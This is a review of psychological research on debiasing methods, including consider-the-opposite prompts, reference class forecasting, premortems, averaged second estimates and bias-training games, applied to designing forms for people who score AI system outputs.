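Four weeks before the exam, students who listed no reasons were as confident as those who listed three reasons for success. Listing three reasons for failure lowered confidence to the level that unprompted students reported five minutes before the exam, but listing twelve did not. After the exam, successful students who listed three reasons why they might have failed showed no hindsight bias, but listing twelve undermined this effect.

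The study also found a planning fallacy. Four weeks before the exam, unprompted students expected to finish preparing 4.4 days before it. Students who answered just before the exam reported finishing 0.3 days before it. Listing three thoughts about failure made predictions more realistic, but listing twelve did not. Listing twelve thoughts about success also made predictions more realistic. The theory predicts this, because students who struggle to find reasons for success should become less hopeful.

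Schwarz and colleagues concluded that "consider the opposite" works only when people don't try too hard. They suggested this could explain why efforts to reduce hindsight bias had generally failed, as a 2004 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Guilbault and others found. But almost none of the earlier studies had reported how hard participants found the task, so nobody could use those studies to test the suggestion.

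### The standing of Sanna's data

There is good reason to doubt these experiments. In 2011 the psychologist Uri Simonsohn raised concerns about Sanna's data with Sanna and his co-authors. According to Retraction Watch's *Invalid data prompt retraction of another paper from psychologist Sanna* (2012), the University of North Carolina, where Sanna had done the research, set up a committee but never published its findings. Sanna resigned from his next post, at the University of Michigan, in May 2012. He asked a journal to withdraw a 2003 paper, saying that "the data were invalid" and that his co-authors were not responsible.

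Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* counts eight retracted papers. The eighth was itself about the feeling of ease in judgments of the past. *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021), a post on psychologist Uli Schimmack's blog Replication Index, counts five retractions among 67 articles, based on the notices in the Web of Science database.

The 2002 hindsight papers had not been retracted when Schimmack wrote in May 2021, nor had a 2003 hindsight paper discussed below. The exam study is not among the retractions that Retraction Watch identifies by title, but it is worth checking the journal's current record before citing it.

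An unretracted paper can still contain unreliable data. Schimmack examined nine effects from six of Sanna's unretracted articles, including the three hindsight papers. All nine were larger than one standard deviation, far above what is typical in this field. He calculated that chance alone would make Sanna's results differ this much from other researchers' results about one time in 25,000. The calculation did not include the exam study.

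Schwarz replied on the blog that he had not been present when Sanna ran the hindsight experiments. He saw no reason why their pattern would not replicate, since many other studies had found similar ones, and he added that the theory predicts the direction of an effect but not its size. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't explain why Sanna's effects were so much larger than other researchers'. The hindsight and exam experiments are better treated as a source of hypotheses than as evidence about how many reasons to ask for.

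### What other researchers found

The most useful test that did not involve Sanna is an experiment by Kadous, Krische and Sedor (2006), which Schwarz and colleagues describe. Professional analysts read about a company's plans and listed 0, 2 or 12 ways the plans might fail. Listing two ways reduced their optimism about the company, but listing twelve did not. The analysts were experienced, and their task was much like an overseer's. The stronger claim, that a long list leaves people more biased than no list at all, comes from Sanna's hindsight experiments, not from this one.

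The broader ease-of-retrieval effect is also in dispute. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 263 studies in which people listed few or many examples before making a judgment. Under the standard conditions, the average correlation between list length and judgment was 0.25, equivalent to a d of about 0.5. After adjusting for journals' tendency to publish successful experiments more readily than failed ones, they estimated correlations between 0.10 and 0.19, or a d of roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

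Schimmack reanalysed their data in Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021). Seven results from groups of fewer than ten people strongly influenced the estimate. When he gave larger samples more weight, the corrected effect was almost exactly zero. He then collected his own set of 128 published tests, of which 83 per cent were statistically significant. From the distribution of their results, he estimated that only 8 per cent would have been significant if researchers had published every test they ran. His analysis has not been peer reviewed, and he is a declared critic of this research.

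Two large direct replications support him, though. Replication Index reports that a team led by David Yeager repeated the assertiveness experiment with 1,323 people in a representative American sample and found no effect. In *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer repeated it with 661 people and also looked for the effect in witnesses' confidence that they had identified the right person. In three of their four studies, the instructions changed how difficult people found the task, as intended, but the researchers found no evidence that this affected confidence or assertiveness ratings.

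That result is a problem for Schwarz's main reply to Schimmack, which was that how difficult a task feels matters, not how many examples it requires. He added that when a task is too obviously difficult, people blame the task and conclude nothing about themselves. This could explain some failures to replicate, but it makes the theory harder to test unless researchers can say in advance how much difficulty is too much.

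The replications may still have little bearing on overseers. People have firm opinions of their own assertiveness, but an overseer reading an unfamiliar answer has no settled opinion of it. Schimmack himself suggests that ease of recall could matter more when people know little about what they are judging, such as how expensive a shop is. Consistent with this, Weingarten and Hutchinson found that the effect under standard conditions was smaller when people recalled information about themselves. They also found weaker effects among experts and people with strong attitudes, which would make experienced overseers less vulnerable, although the analysts in the 2006 experiment were experienced too.

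### How to detect and avoid an excessive quota

The protocol's author can request a short list of reasons without settling this dispute, because a short list avoids the effect if it is real and saves the overseer time either way. The short list has a drawback only if the best objection tends to come to mind late, and these studies give no evidence that it does.

To test whether a form asks for too many objections, its author can randomly assign overseers to versions with, say, two lines and eight lines. If those with eight lines keep their first scores more often, or feel surer of them, the quota is too high. Random assignment matters because blank lines alone don't show that the quota is too high. An overseer may leave them blank because the answer has few faults, and would then be right to feel confident. The form should also let people report that they searched and found no good objection,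 because difficulty finding even one, unlike difficulty finding a twelfth, is evidence in the answer's favour.

The remedy with the best support is to ask for a small, fixed number of reasons. Kadous and colleagues found a benefit with two. Researchers have also tried to stop people from treating the difficulty as evidence. In *The Role of Ease of Retrieval and Attribution in Memory Judgments*, people who had to recall 12 childhood events were more likely to conclude that they had forgotten much of their childhood than people who had to recall 4. This effect weakened when the researchers led participants to blame the task and not their memory. A form that asks for counterarguments could likewise include a note that most people find the question hard. The meaning people give to ease is evidently flexible, since the experiments in *The Malleable Meaning of Subjective Ease* reversed the usual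 effect by describing ease differently.

### Going past the right answer

Explaining the difficulty away can also go wrong, judging by another experiment in the 2003 paper by Sanna and Schwarz mentioned above. The experiment is as doubtful as the other hindsight work, but it illustrates overcorrection clearly. On the day before the American presidential election of 2000, participants predicted how far Al Gore would lead George W. Bush in the popular vote. After Gore conceded, they tried to recall their predictions. Some first listed 12 ways Gore could have won. The researchers then told part of this group that only people who knew a lot about politics might be able to complete such a difficult task.

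| Before recalling | Lead predicted for Gore (points) | Lead recalled (points) | Error in recall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 4.45 | 0.58 | −3.87 |
| 12 ways Gore could have won | 5.26 | 0.61 | −4.65 |
| The same list, with the difficulty explained | 4.71 | 7.52 | +2.81 |

Once participants had another explanation for the difficulty, they relied on their twelve arguments and remembered being more confident of a Gore victory than they had been. The researchers called this a new bias in the opposite direction. The average error was still smaller than without the list, so whether the intervention helped depends on whether its designer cares about the size of the error or its direction.

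People can't tell from a list of counterarguments how large their original error was. Mussweiler and Strack's students may have overshot for the same reason. A correct judgment is the hardest case, because any adjustment makes it worse.

### Averaging and loss of confidence

Psychologists have proposed two mechanisms by which a prompt could reduce a bias without helping anyone to recognise an error. On the averaging account, people form a second judgment from the counterarguments and settle somewhere between the two:

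new judgment = (1 − w) × first judgment + w × alternative judgment

Here w is the weight given to the alternative, from 0 to 1. On the uncertainty account, counterarguments merely make people less sure, and people who are less sure stay closer to the middle of the scale:

new judgment = middle + k × (first judgment − middle)

Here k is also between 0 and 1, and a smaller k means a greater loss of confidence. Axt and To list increased uncertainty as one suggested reason why considering the opposite works. Another is that people rely less on how easily they can imagine an outcome when they judge its likelihood.

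Suppose an overseer gives two summaries 90 points each, when one deserves 70 and the other 90. If the overseer then averages each score with an alternative score of 50, both become 70. The uncertainty account gives the same result if the middle is 50 and k is one half. The poor summary's score is now correct, but the good one's is 20 points too low, so the total error is still 20 points. Yet the prompt would appear to work very well in a trial where most summaries were poor and had inflated scores.

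A trial can distinguish real correction from averaging or loss of confidence if it includes answers whose correct scores are known, some of which overseers already score correctly. Real correction changes the wrong scores and leaves the right ones roughly the same, while averaging and loss of confidence change both. Low scores are particularly informative. If overseers are too generous throughout, they may give 30 to a summary that deserves 20. Correction would lower that score, whereas loss of confidence would raise it towards the middle of the scale, for example to 40.

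To test whether overseers are averaging or only losing confidence, the author could ask one group to imagine that a summary has a minor fault and another to imagine a serious one. If overseers average, the second group's scores should fall further. If they only become less sure, both groups should give similar scores and report less confidence in them. Hirt and Markman's first two studies counted against both explanations, but they tested forecasts, not the marking of answers.

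Stated confidence needs a similar check, because people who become less confident in all their answers also become less overconfident, even if they are no better at telling which of their answers are right. In the following invented example, an overseer approves 100 answers, of which 60 are correct.

| | Average confidence, correct answers | Average confidence, wrong answers | Gap between them | Overconfidence |
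|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prompt | 84% | 74% | 10 points | 20 points |
| General loss of confidence | 67% | 62% | 5 points | 5 points |
| Real correction | 84% | 59% | 25 points | 14 points |

The general loss of confidence has halved the gap between confidence in correct answers and confidence in wrong ones, and an employer needs that gap to know which approvals to check again. The general loss still looks better if a trial measures only overconfidence, so a trial should report confidence separately for correct and wrong answers.

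When correct scores are not available, scores that bunch around the middle of the scale after the prompt are a warning that the protocol may only be making overseers cautious. They are not conclusive, because removing random error also reduces the spread.

None of the counterargument experiments described here tested a remedy for overcorrection. Overseers who can give an objection zero points can leave a good judgment unchanged, but this option will not help an overseer who takes the prompt itself as a hint that the score must change.

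### Objections that nobody takes seriously

A prompt can also fail because people put too little effort into answering it, as some volunteers did in *Reasons for Confidence*. An overseer in a hurry might write that a summary "could be clearer" and approve it anyway.

This could plausibly leave the overseer surer than before, since answering a feeble objection can feel like a fair examination of the case. A similar process may help explain the ease-of-retrieval effect. Weingarten and Hutchinson credit Tormala and colleagues with the idea that people who must produce many arguments for one side may start to think of arguments for the other side without being asked. For someone listing objections, those would be reasons to keep the first answer. Weingarten and Hutchinson found that the feeling of ease accounted for only one third to one half of the effect, so a process like this may contribute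 to the rest, but their analysis did not show that it does.

*Reasons for Confidence* provides indirect evidence that weak objections don't strengthen people's views, since those who rated their own objections as weak were not more confident. The evidence is indirect because nobody was assigned weak objections. It suggests that token objections usually don't change the views of the people who write them. But they can still do harm, because a supervisor who sees two objections on the form may trust the approval more than it deserves.

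Objections that would fit any answer are the clearest sign of this. To check for them, a supervisor can remove the names from a batch of forms and ask a colleague to match the objections to the answers. If the colleague does no better than chance, the overseers are not writing about the answers in front of them. Another sign is that scores change no more after a serious objection than after a trivial one.

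Wänke, Bless and Biller's experiment suggests a remedy, although they designed it for another purpose. One overseer could write the objections and another could read them before giving the final score. The reader would not feel how hard the objections were to produce and would have less reason to defend the first answer. But readers in the experiment were influenced more by many arguments than by few. An overseer may likewise be impressed by a long list of trivial faults, so the writer should still keep the list short.

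## How to take the outside view and make a second estimate

A judge who looks for counterarguments uses only their own knowledge of the case. The outside view adds the results of similar past cases, which the judge can often look up. To make a second estimate, the judge answers again from different assumptions, without new evidence, and averages the two answers.

In a story reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls writing a textbook with a team and asking a colleague how long similar teams had taken to finish from the same stage. The colleague said that about 40 per cent had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven or eight years. The colleague had known this all along, but until Kahneman asked, he had thought only about the team's own book.

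### Why plans leave out the past

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguished information about the case itself from information about how similar cases turned out. Planners rely mostly on the first kind. They picture the work going ahead and add up the time for each step. But a building opens on schedule only if no supplier is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If there are ten such independent mishaps, each with a 1 in 20 chance, the chance of at least one is 40 per cent. Planners often add some time for delays, but usually too little, because they anchor on the original date. The completion times of earlier buildings already include the effects of such mishaps, so a forecaster who starts from them doesn't have to think of each one.

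Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, blamed over-optimistic forecasts on decision makers' same habit of treating their problem as unique and neglecting the statistics of the past. Kahneman and Tversky thought that knowing a case in detail, or being deeply involved in it, makes it seem more unusual. An overseer who has spent an hour on one AI system's answer may therefore be especially likely to forget how often such answers fail.

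### The five steps

Kahneman and Tversky's procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a reference class, a group of comparable cases whose results are known or can be estimated.
2. Find the average result in the class and how widely the results vary.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the present case.
4. Assess how well such estimates predict results, as a correlation from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect).
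5. Start from the class average and move towards the intuitive estimate, but only by the fraction of the distance that the correlation gives.

As a formula:

forecast = class average + correlation × (intuitive estimate − class average)

In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. The publisher thinks that, given two manuscripts, he could pick the better seller 80 per cent of the time. Kahneman and Tversky turn this into a rough correlation by doubling it and subtracting one, which gives 0.6. The forecast is then:

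4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

The correction is needed because people tend to make predictions as extreme as their impressions. An editor who likes a manuscript better than 95 per cent of its rivals will predict sales in the top 5 per cent. But sales also depend on luck and on other things the editor can't see in the manuscript, and most outstanding manuscripts will not also have outstanding luck. If impressions had no relation to sales, the best forecast for every book would be 4,000 copies.

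Step 4 is the hardest, and the shortcut in the example is crude, as Kahneman and Tversky acknowledge. If impressions and sales both followed bell curves and rose together along a straight line, picking the better seller 80 per cent of the time would imply a correlation of about 0.81, and the forecast would be about 10,500. An employer who has kept overseers' scores and the results of later audits can calculate the correlation directly.

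The reference class also provides a check on confidence. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people give a range they are 98 per cent sure contains the true value, the value typically falls outside it more than 25 per cent of the time. They suggest calculating the range instead:

width for this case = width for the class × √(1 − correlation²)

With a correlation of 0.6, the range for one book is still 80 per cent as wide as the range for the whole class. The formula assumes bell curves, but it shows that knowing a lot about a case reduces uncertainty less than most people expect.

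A forecaster who follows these steps will hardly ever predict a record-breaking success. Kahneman and Tversky accept this, but reply that anyone who tries to predict the few exceptional results will also predict many that don't happen. This is a good argument when errors in either direction are about equally harmful. It is weaker for an overseer looking for rare but dangerous outputs, who should not let a reassuring average outweigh a specific warning sign.

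### Recalling past delays is not enough

When Kahneman and Tversky proposed the procedure, nobody had tested it systematically. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, later tested a simpler version on students' own work.

Students close to finishing an honours thesis predicted that they would need another 34 days on average, and took 55. When researchers asked how long it would take if everything went as poorly as it possibly could, the average answer was 49 days, which was still too short. In another study, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71 per cent of their thoughts were about plans for the work and only 7 per cent were about their past experience. Most could remember earlier delays but tended to blame temporary circumstances.

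The researchers then gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. One group predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments, and the researchers asked them to keep this in mind. A third group did the same, then also worked out the date they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern and described a plausible way this could happen.

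| Before predicting | Days predicted | Days taken | Average size of error (days) | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recall | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Recalled similar assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Recalled them and connected them with this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |

Recall alone had no reliable effect, even though students in every group remembered usually finishing only about a day before the deadline. When students connected the past with the present assignment, the bias almost disappeared. But the errors didn't get smaller, because some students now predicted dates that were too late. Removing the bias helps a manager who adds up many predictions, since the errors will largely cancel, but it doesn't help a customer waiting for one repair.

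The students also may not have used their own histories. Their predictions were not significantly related to the finishing times they had recalled, so the exercise may just have prompted them to choose a later date.

In *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, Friesdorf (2020) tested a more structured version in four experiments with 1,425 people. Participants listed similar past projects and said how much earlier or later than predicted they had finished each one. In three of the four experiments, their predictions for a current project were less optimistic than those of control groups.

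In the last experiment, with American adults, the control groups finished 0.44 days later than they had predicted, and the groups that recalled past projects finished 0.42 days earlier than predicted. The procedure replaced optimism with about the same amount of pessimism. Some participants also received the average of their past results and instructions to use it, but this made no detectable difference.

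Memory may be part of the problem. In two of Friesdorf's six studies, participants recalled having finished past projects slightly earlier than predicted. If people remember their record as better than it was, a reference class drawn from memory will contain the bias it is supposed to correct, so written records are safer.

Overseers may overestimate how long a task will take, because they usually judge someone else's plan. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when other students would finish, the observers relied more on past experience than the students did and predicted times that were too long.

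### Budgets for public projects

Planners of roads and railways call the outside view reference class forecasting. They collect the cost overruns of finished projects, decide what risk of going over budget is acceptable, and add the corresponding percentage to the estimate. For example, if one in five past projects exceeded its estimate by more than 50%, adding 50% to the new estimate should leave a one in five risk of going over budget. The British government made the method compulsory for large projects in 2003. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, reports that the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005.

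Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, studied 107 major projects and found that Britain's average cost overrun fell from 38 per cent before the rule to 5 per cent after it. Britain also exceeded its target for the probability of finishing within budget by 12 per cent, while the United States, which had not adopted the method, fell 17 per cent short.

The difference is large, but other changes could explain part of it because nobody assigned projects to the method at random. The British government no longer holds the records of the earlier projects, so the figure of 38 per cent comes from an older Treasury review.

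A smaller overrun doesn't mean that a project cost less. If a project budgeted at £100 million costs £138 million, the overrun is 38 per cent. If planners had budgeted £131 million for the same project and it still cost £138 million, the overrun would be 5 per cent. The second budget is the better forecast, and the method is meant to improve forecasts. But people may also spend money because it is in the budget, in which case the forecast is accurate partly because it raised the cost.

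Some planners deliberately understate costs to get their projects approved. Flyvbjerg expected the method to do little about this, but Kahneman told Park that it should still help as long as independent agencies did the checking. By the same reasoning, a developer who wants an AI system approved should not choose the cases that overseers compare it with.

In *Reference class forecasting* (2025), Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 papers and found mostly favourable results, with some exceptions. Among 420 Turkish building projects, reference class forecasting was the most accurate method before the design stage, but other methods did better once detailed estimates were available. A study of Icelandic transport projects found no clear reason to adopt it, perhaps because forecasts there were already fairly accurate. Paul Chapman found that Swedish road and rail projects typically overran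 by only 2.7 per cent, so Swedish planners would overcorrect if they added a percentage based on Britain's earlier record.

Reference classes can also lead people to reject good cases along with bad ones. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. Using a reference class would have prevented some losses by stopping bad projects, but it would also have stopped some worthwhile ones, and the projects' overall economic performance would not have improved. An overseer who marks down every answer from an unreliable system will also reject some correct answers.

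### Forecasting training in the Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project tested a short training course that warned people about common biases and taught them to use reference classes and to average estimates when they had several. The project's volunteers forecast political and economic events in tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community, and the researchers randomly assigned some of them to the course. In 2014 Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported that the training made forecasts more accurate.

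In 2016 Welton Chang and colleagues reported that, over four years of tournaments, volunteers who had the training, which took less than an hour, had Brier scores 6 to 11 per cent better than untrained volunteers. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If untrained volunteers scored 0.20, trained ones would score between about 0.178 and 0.188.

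This improvement is small but impressive for such a short lesson, because the volunteers were forecasting real events over long periods. But the lesson had several parts, so the result can't show how much of the gain came from reference classes. The volunteers also eventually learned whether their forecasts were right, which many overseers never do.

### A case belongs to many classes

The main objection to the outside view is that every case belongs to many classes, whose averages can differ widely. Cantarelli and colleagues cite average cost overruns of 73 per cent for information technology projects and 40 per cent for rail projects. New signalling software for a railway belongs to both classes. Adding the average overrun to a £100 million estimate gives £173 million if the software is classed as information technology and £140 million if it is classed as rail, and anyone who wants the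 project approved will prefer to compare it with rail projects.

Kahneman and Tversky recommend choosing a comparison group that balances similarity to the case at hand against the number of cases available. For a new book, other books by the same author are a natural comparison, but there may be few of them, and the new book could fall outside their range. Hardback novels are plentiful but vary widely. Books on the same topic may be the best choice. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 52 projects that faced the same trade-off. As the researchers matched projects on more characteristics, forecasts became more accurate but less reliable, because fewer projects were left.

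Another reply is to keep a broad class and give the most similar cases more weight. In one version, experts choose the weights, which may bring back the bias that the reference class was meant to remove. A statistician can also combine a narrow class with a broad one. Suppose that 3 of an AI system's 5 earlier summaries of contracts contained a serious error, compared with 20 of its 200 summaries of all kinds. Five cases are too few to establish an error rate of 60 per cent, but the general rate of 10 per cent would ignore a warning. The statistician might count the broad class as 20 extra cases, 2 of them with errors:

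(3 + 2) / (5 + 20) = 20 per cent

Choosing 20 extra cases is a judgment. The number should be higher if the system's error rate varies little from one kind of summary to another.

None of these replies identifies a single correct reference class, but a protocol can make it harder to pick a class because it gives the answer someone wants. The protocol's author can set the rule for choosing a class before anyone sees the case, and check on older cases which rule would have predicted best. If two reasonable classes still give different rates, the overseer should report both. Often the decision will be the same whichever rate is right.

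The form should include an explicit question about the results of similar past cases. The term "outside view" alone is too vague. LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* points out that people now also use it for other things.

### When an AI output has no obvious class

Sometimes asking a different question makes cases comparable. Kahneman and Tversky point out that even when the development costs of two unrelated products are hard to compare, one can compare the percentages by which they went over budget. Similarly, an overseer who faces an unfamiliar kind of answer could ask how often answers they had approved with the same confidence later failed an audit.

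The overseer can also divide the answer into familiar parts. Suppose that a system writes a policy proposal unlike anything it has produced before, with 12 citations. If 4 per cent of the system's citations in earlier audits were false, and errors occur independently, the chance of at least one false citation is:

1 − 0.96¹² ≈ 39 per cent

If false citations tend to occur together, the chance is lower. Either way, the overseer has good reason to check the citations, even without a reference class for the whole proposal.

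The reference class should include answers the employer picked at random to audit. If the employer investigates only complaints, the results will be a poor guide to ordinary answers. A new version of the system may also have a different error rate, so old audits can be misleading.

For some problems, neither approach works. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of a cure for leukaemia as an example of an essentially unique problem, for which forecasters have to rely on the details of the case. An overseer facing such a problem should record that no suitable reference class exists and ask for a closer check, rather than use an irrelevant average that could become an anchor.

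### Imagining that the plan has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein proposed the premortem, in which people imagine that their plan has already failed and write down why. It has more in common with "consider the opposite" than with the outside view. Someone who takes the outside view doesn't need to know how a plan might fail, because they judge the chance of failure by how often similar plans have failed.

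A 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people explained an event differently, and at greater length, when they took it as certain. Supporters of the premortem often cite the study as showing that the method makes people 30 per cent better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes, but it examined the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether those reasons were correct.

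In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem. They asked students to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic, and the premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than writing a critique or listing its disadvantages did. The experiment measured only confidence, so it could not show whether the students had become better judges of the plan or just less confident in general.

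Experiments with related instructions give little reason to expect more accurate forecasts. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues describe a study by Byram in which making a pessimistic prediction first had no effect on when people predicted they would finish a task, or on the accuracy of those predictions. The thesis students Buehler and colleagues studied made worst-case predictions that were less biased than their best guesses but just as inaccurate, with both off by an average of 23 days.

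A premortem can suggest what to check even if it doesn't help estimate the probability of failure. For example, an overseer who has to approve an AI agent's plan for moving a database might imagine that customers' records have disappeared, realise that the plan doesn't mention a backup, and ask for one.

### Estimating again and averaging

Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig proposed a method they called dialectical bootstrapping for getting a second opinion from the same person. People make an estimate and then assume that it is wrong. They consider which of their assumptions might have been mistaken, and whether those mistakes would make the estimate too high or too low. They then make a second estimate from this new perspective, and the average of the two is their final answer.

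The first part resembles "consider the opposite". Averaging adds a rule for how far to move, which counterarguments alone don't supply.

Averaging works best when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. The error of the average is half the sum of the two errors, with overestimates counted as positive and underestimates as negative:

error of the average = (first error + second error) / 2

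Suppose the true value is 100. Estimates of 130 and 90 have errors of +30 and −10, which partly cancel, so their average of 110 is only 10 too high. Estimates of 130 and 120 have errors of +30 and +20, which don't cancel, so their average of 125 is 25 too high, the same as the average size of the two errors. That average is better than the first estimate only because the second estimate was closer to the true value.

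A second estimate can be much less accurate than the first and still improve the answer when the two are averaged. Suppose the true value is 100 and the first estimate is 130. The average is closer to 100 than the first estimate whenever the second is between 10 and 130. A second estimate of 20 is 80 too low, but it gives an average of 75, which is off by 25 instead of 30. If the second estimate is 140, the average is 135, which is further off than the first estimate.

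The second estimate should start from different assumptions. Someone who repeats the same reasoning will probably make an error in the same direction, and averaging the two estimates will then leave most of the bias in place.

### How much a second estimate helps

In their 2009 study, Herzog and Hertwig asked people to estimate the dates of historical events twice. Averaging a person's two estimates reduced the error by about 4 per cent when people had followed the instructions for the second estimate, and by almost nothing when they had simply estimated again. Averaging one person's estimate with another person's reduced it by about 7 per cent. Fasolo and colleagues list Herzog and Hertwig's method among the techniques that have improved accuracy, but in 2013 Chris White and John Antonakis disputed how the study had measured the gain. Herzog and Hertwig defended their result in a reply.

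The evidence that averaging two guesses helps in general is stronger. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked for a second guess without any instructions for reflection. Averaging reduced the error by about 6 per cent when the second guess came immediately and about 16 per cent when it came three weeks later. The two studies measured error differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. In 2014 Sara Steegen and colleagues repeated Vul and Pashler's experiment with a preregistered plan and again found a benefit both immediately and after three weeks.

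Waiting probably helps because people forget some of their earlier reasoning. An overseer who can't wait three weeks could score a batch of answers and rescore them the next day with the first scores hidden, though a day may be too short to gain much of the benefit.

A second estimate helps more when it comes from a different person. In 2018 Dennie van Dolder and Martijn van den Assem analysed more than a million guesses from promotional events at a Dutch casino chain, where visitors estimated the number of objects in a large container. Averaging one person's guesses improved accuracy, especially when time had passed between them. But the average of many guesses by the same person was barely better than the average of two guesses by different people. An employer who can arrange a second judgment should therefore get it from a second overseer, preferably one who is likely to make different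 mistakes.

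## What debiasing training achieves, how long it lasts and whether it transfers

The methods described so far mostly prompt people while they are making a judgment. Debiasing training teaches such methods in advance, so an employer could train overseers once instead of adding questions to every form. For that to work, the benefit has to last for months and carry over to problems quite unlike the exercises.

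### What happens in a session

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested two computer games and two videos. Their sponsor, a research agency of the American intelligence services, had chosen six biases that it thought affected intelligence analysis. The first game and video dealt with three of them:

- confirmation bias
- the bias blind spot, which is the belief that one is less biased than other people
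- the fundamental attribution error, which is explaining what people do by their character and overlooking their situation

The second game and video dealt with the other three:

- anchoring
- social projection, which is assuming that other people think and feel as one does oneself
- over-reliance on representativeness, which is judging how likely something is by how typical it looks

Each video lasted about 30 minutes. A narrator defined the biases, actors demonstrated them, and viewers heard advice such as considering other explanations and looking for evidence against their view.

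The games took about an hour and gave similar advice, but they also made players commit the errors. In *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player looks for a missing neighbour and must make decisions on limited evidence, such as how to test a suspicion. After each of the three levels, experts explain the biases and players guess how biased they were. The game then shows them the actual result and gives them practice problems, with immediate feedback on each answer.

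Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) later used the same game in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* and describe one of its problems. A cake has turned out well although the baker replaced three of the usual ingredients with margarine, honey and brown flour. Players learn that the baker can test whether the honey was responsible by baking the cake again with sugar and keeping the other two substitutes. A second cake with honey would provide little evidence, because it could turn out well for some other reason.

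### Games and videos compared

In the two experiments, 243 and 238 people completed the laboratory session. They took a test of bias before the training and another immediately afterwards. About four in five also took a third test online, 8 weeks later in the first experiment and 12 weeks later in the second. Scores ran from 0 (no biased answers) to 100 (all answers biased), and they fell by these amounts:

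| Training | Reduction at once | Reduction at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% |
| First video | 19% | 20% |
| Second game | 32% | 24% |
| Second video | 26% | 19% |

About three quarters of the games' initial effect remained two or three months later. The results for individual biases varied more. The table gives them as standardised effect sizes (d).

| Bias | Game, at once | Game, follow-up | Video, at once | Video, follow-up |
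|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Social projection | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Representativeness | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

The game's effect on confirmation bias halved within eight weeks, while its effect on the bias blind spot hardly changed. The video reduced anchoring as much as the game did.

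Morewedge and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the biases and tell them apart. Straight after training, people who had watched a video did better on this test than people who had played a game. In the first experiment, the video group's scores rose from 35 to 69 out of 100, and the game group's rose from 36 to 59. Yet the game players' own judgments improved more. An employer who tests trained overseers on the definitions of biases may therefore learn little about how they judge.

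### How much of the improvement comes from training

Neither experiment had an untrained group, so the figures may include improvement that would have happened without training, because people often do better on a test when they have already taken one like it. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) reports that Rhodes and colleagues checked this by showing some people a video unrelated to bias. Eight weeks later these people were less biased than they had been just after the video, but they had improved less than people who played the games.

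The values of d are also hard to compare with those from other studies. Morewedge and colleagues compared people with their own earlier scores. Where they give enough detail to check, their d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, not of the scores. If scores are equally spread out on both tests, the two are related as follows:

standard deviation of changes = standard deviation of scores × √(2 × (1 − correlation between the tests))

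If scores before and after training have a correlation of 0.68, for example, the standard deviation of the changes is 0.8 times that of the scores. An improvement with an effect size of 0.8 in a comparison of two groups would then have an effect size of 1.0 when divided by the standard deviation of the changes.

Sellier and colleagues did compare people trained with the first game to untrained people. Among 225 business students, those who had been trained showed less bias blind spot (d = 0.50) and were less prone to a bias very close to the fundamental attribution error (d = 0.63). These effects are smaller than the game's follow-up effects in the table, but still respectable for a session of about an hour and a half.

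Korteling and colleagues reject the anchoring results because people's answers were too inconsistent across the anchoring questions. Poor questions are usually more likely to hide an effect than to create one, so the reduction in anchoring may well be real. But it is unclear what the questions measured, and whether someone who improves on them would resist being anchored by a colleague's score of 90.

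### The average of many trials

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials of debiasing training in education, with 10,941 participants. The main estimate, from 41 of these trials, is an effect of g = 0.26 compared with control groups (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). This means that the average trained student did better than about 60 per cent of untrained students.

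If overseers overrate answers by 12 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10, an effect of that size would reduce the average error to 9.4 points.

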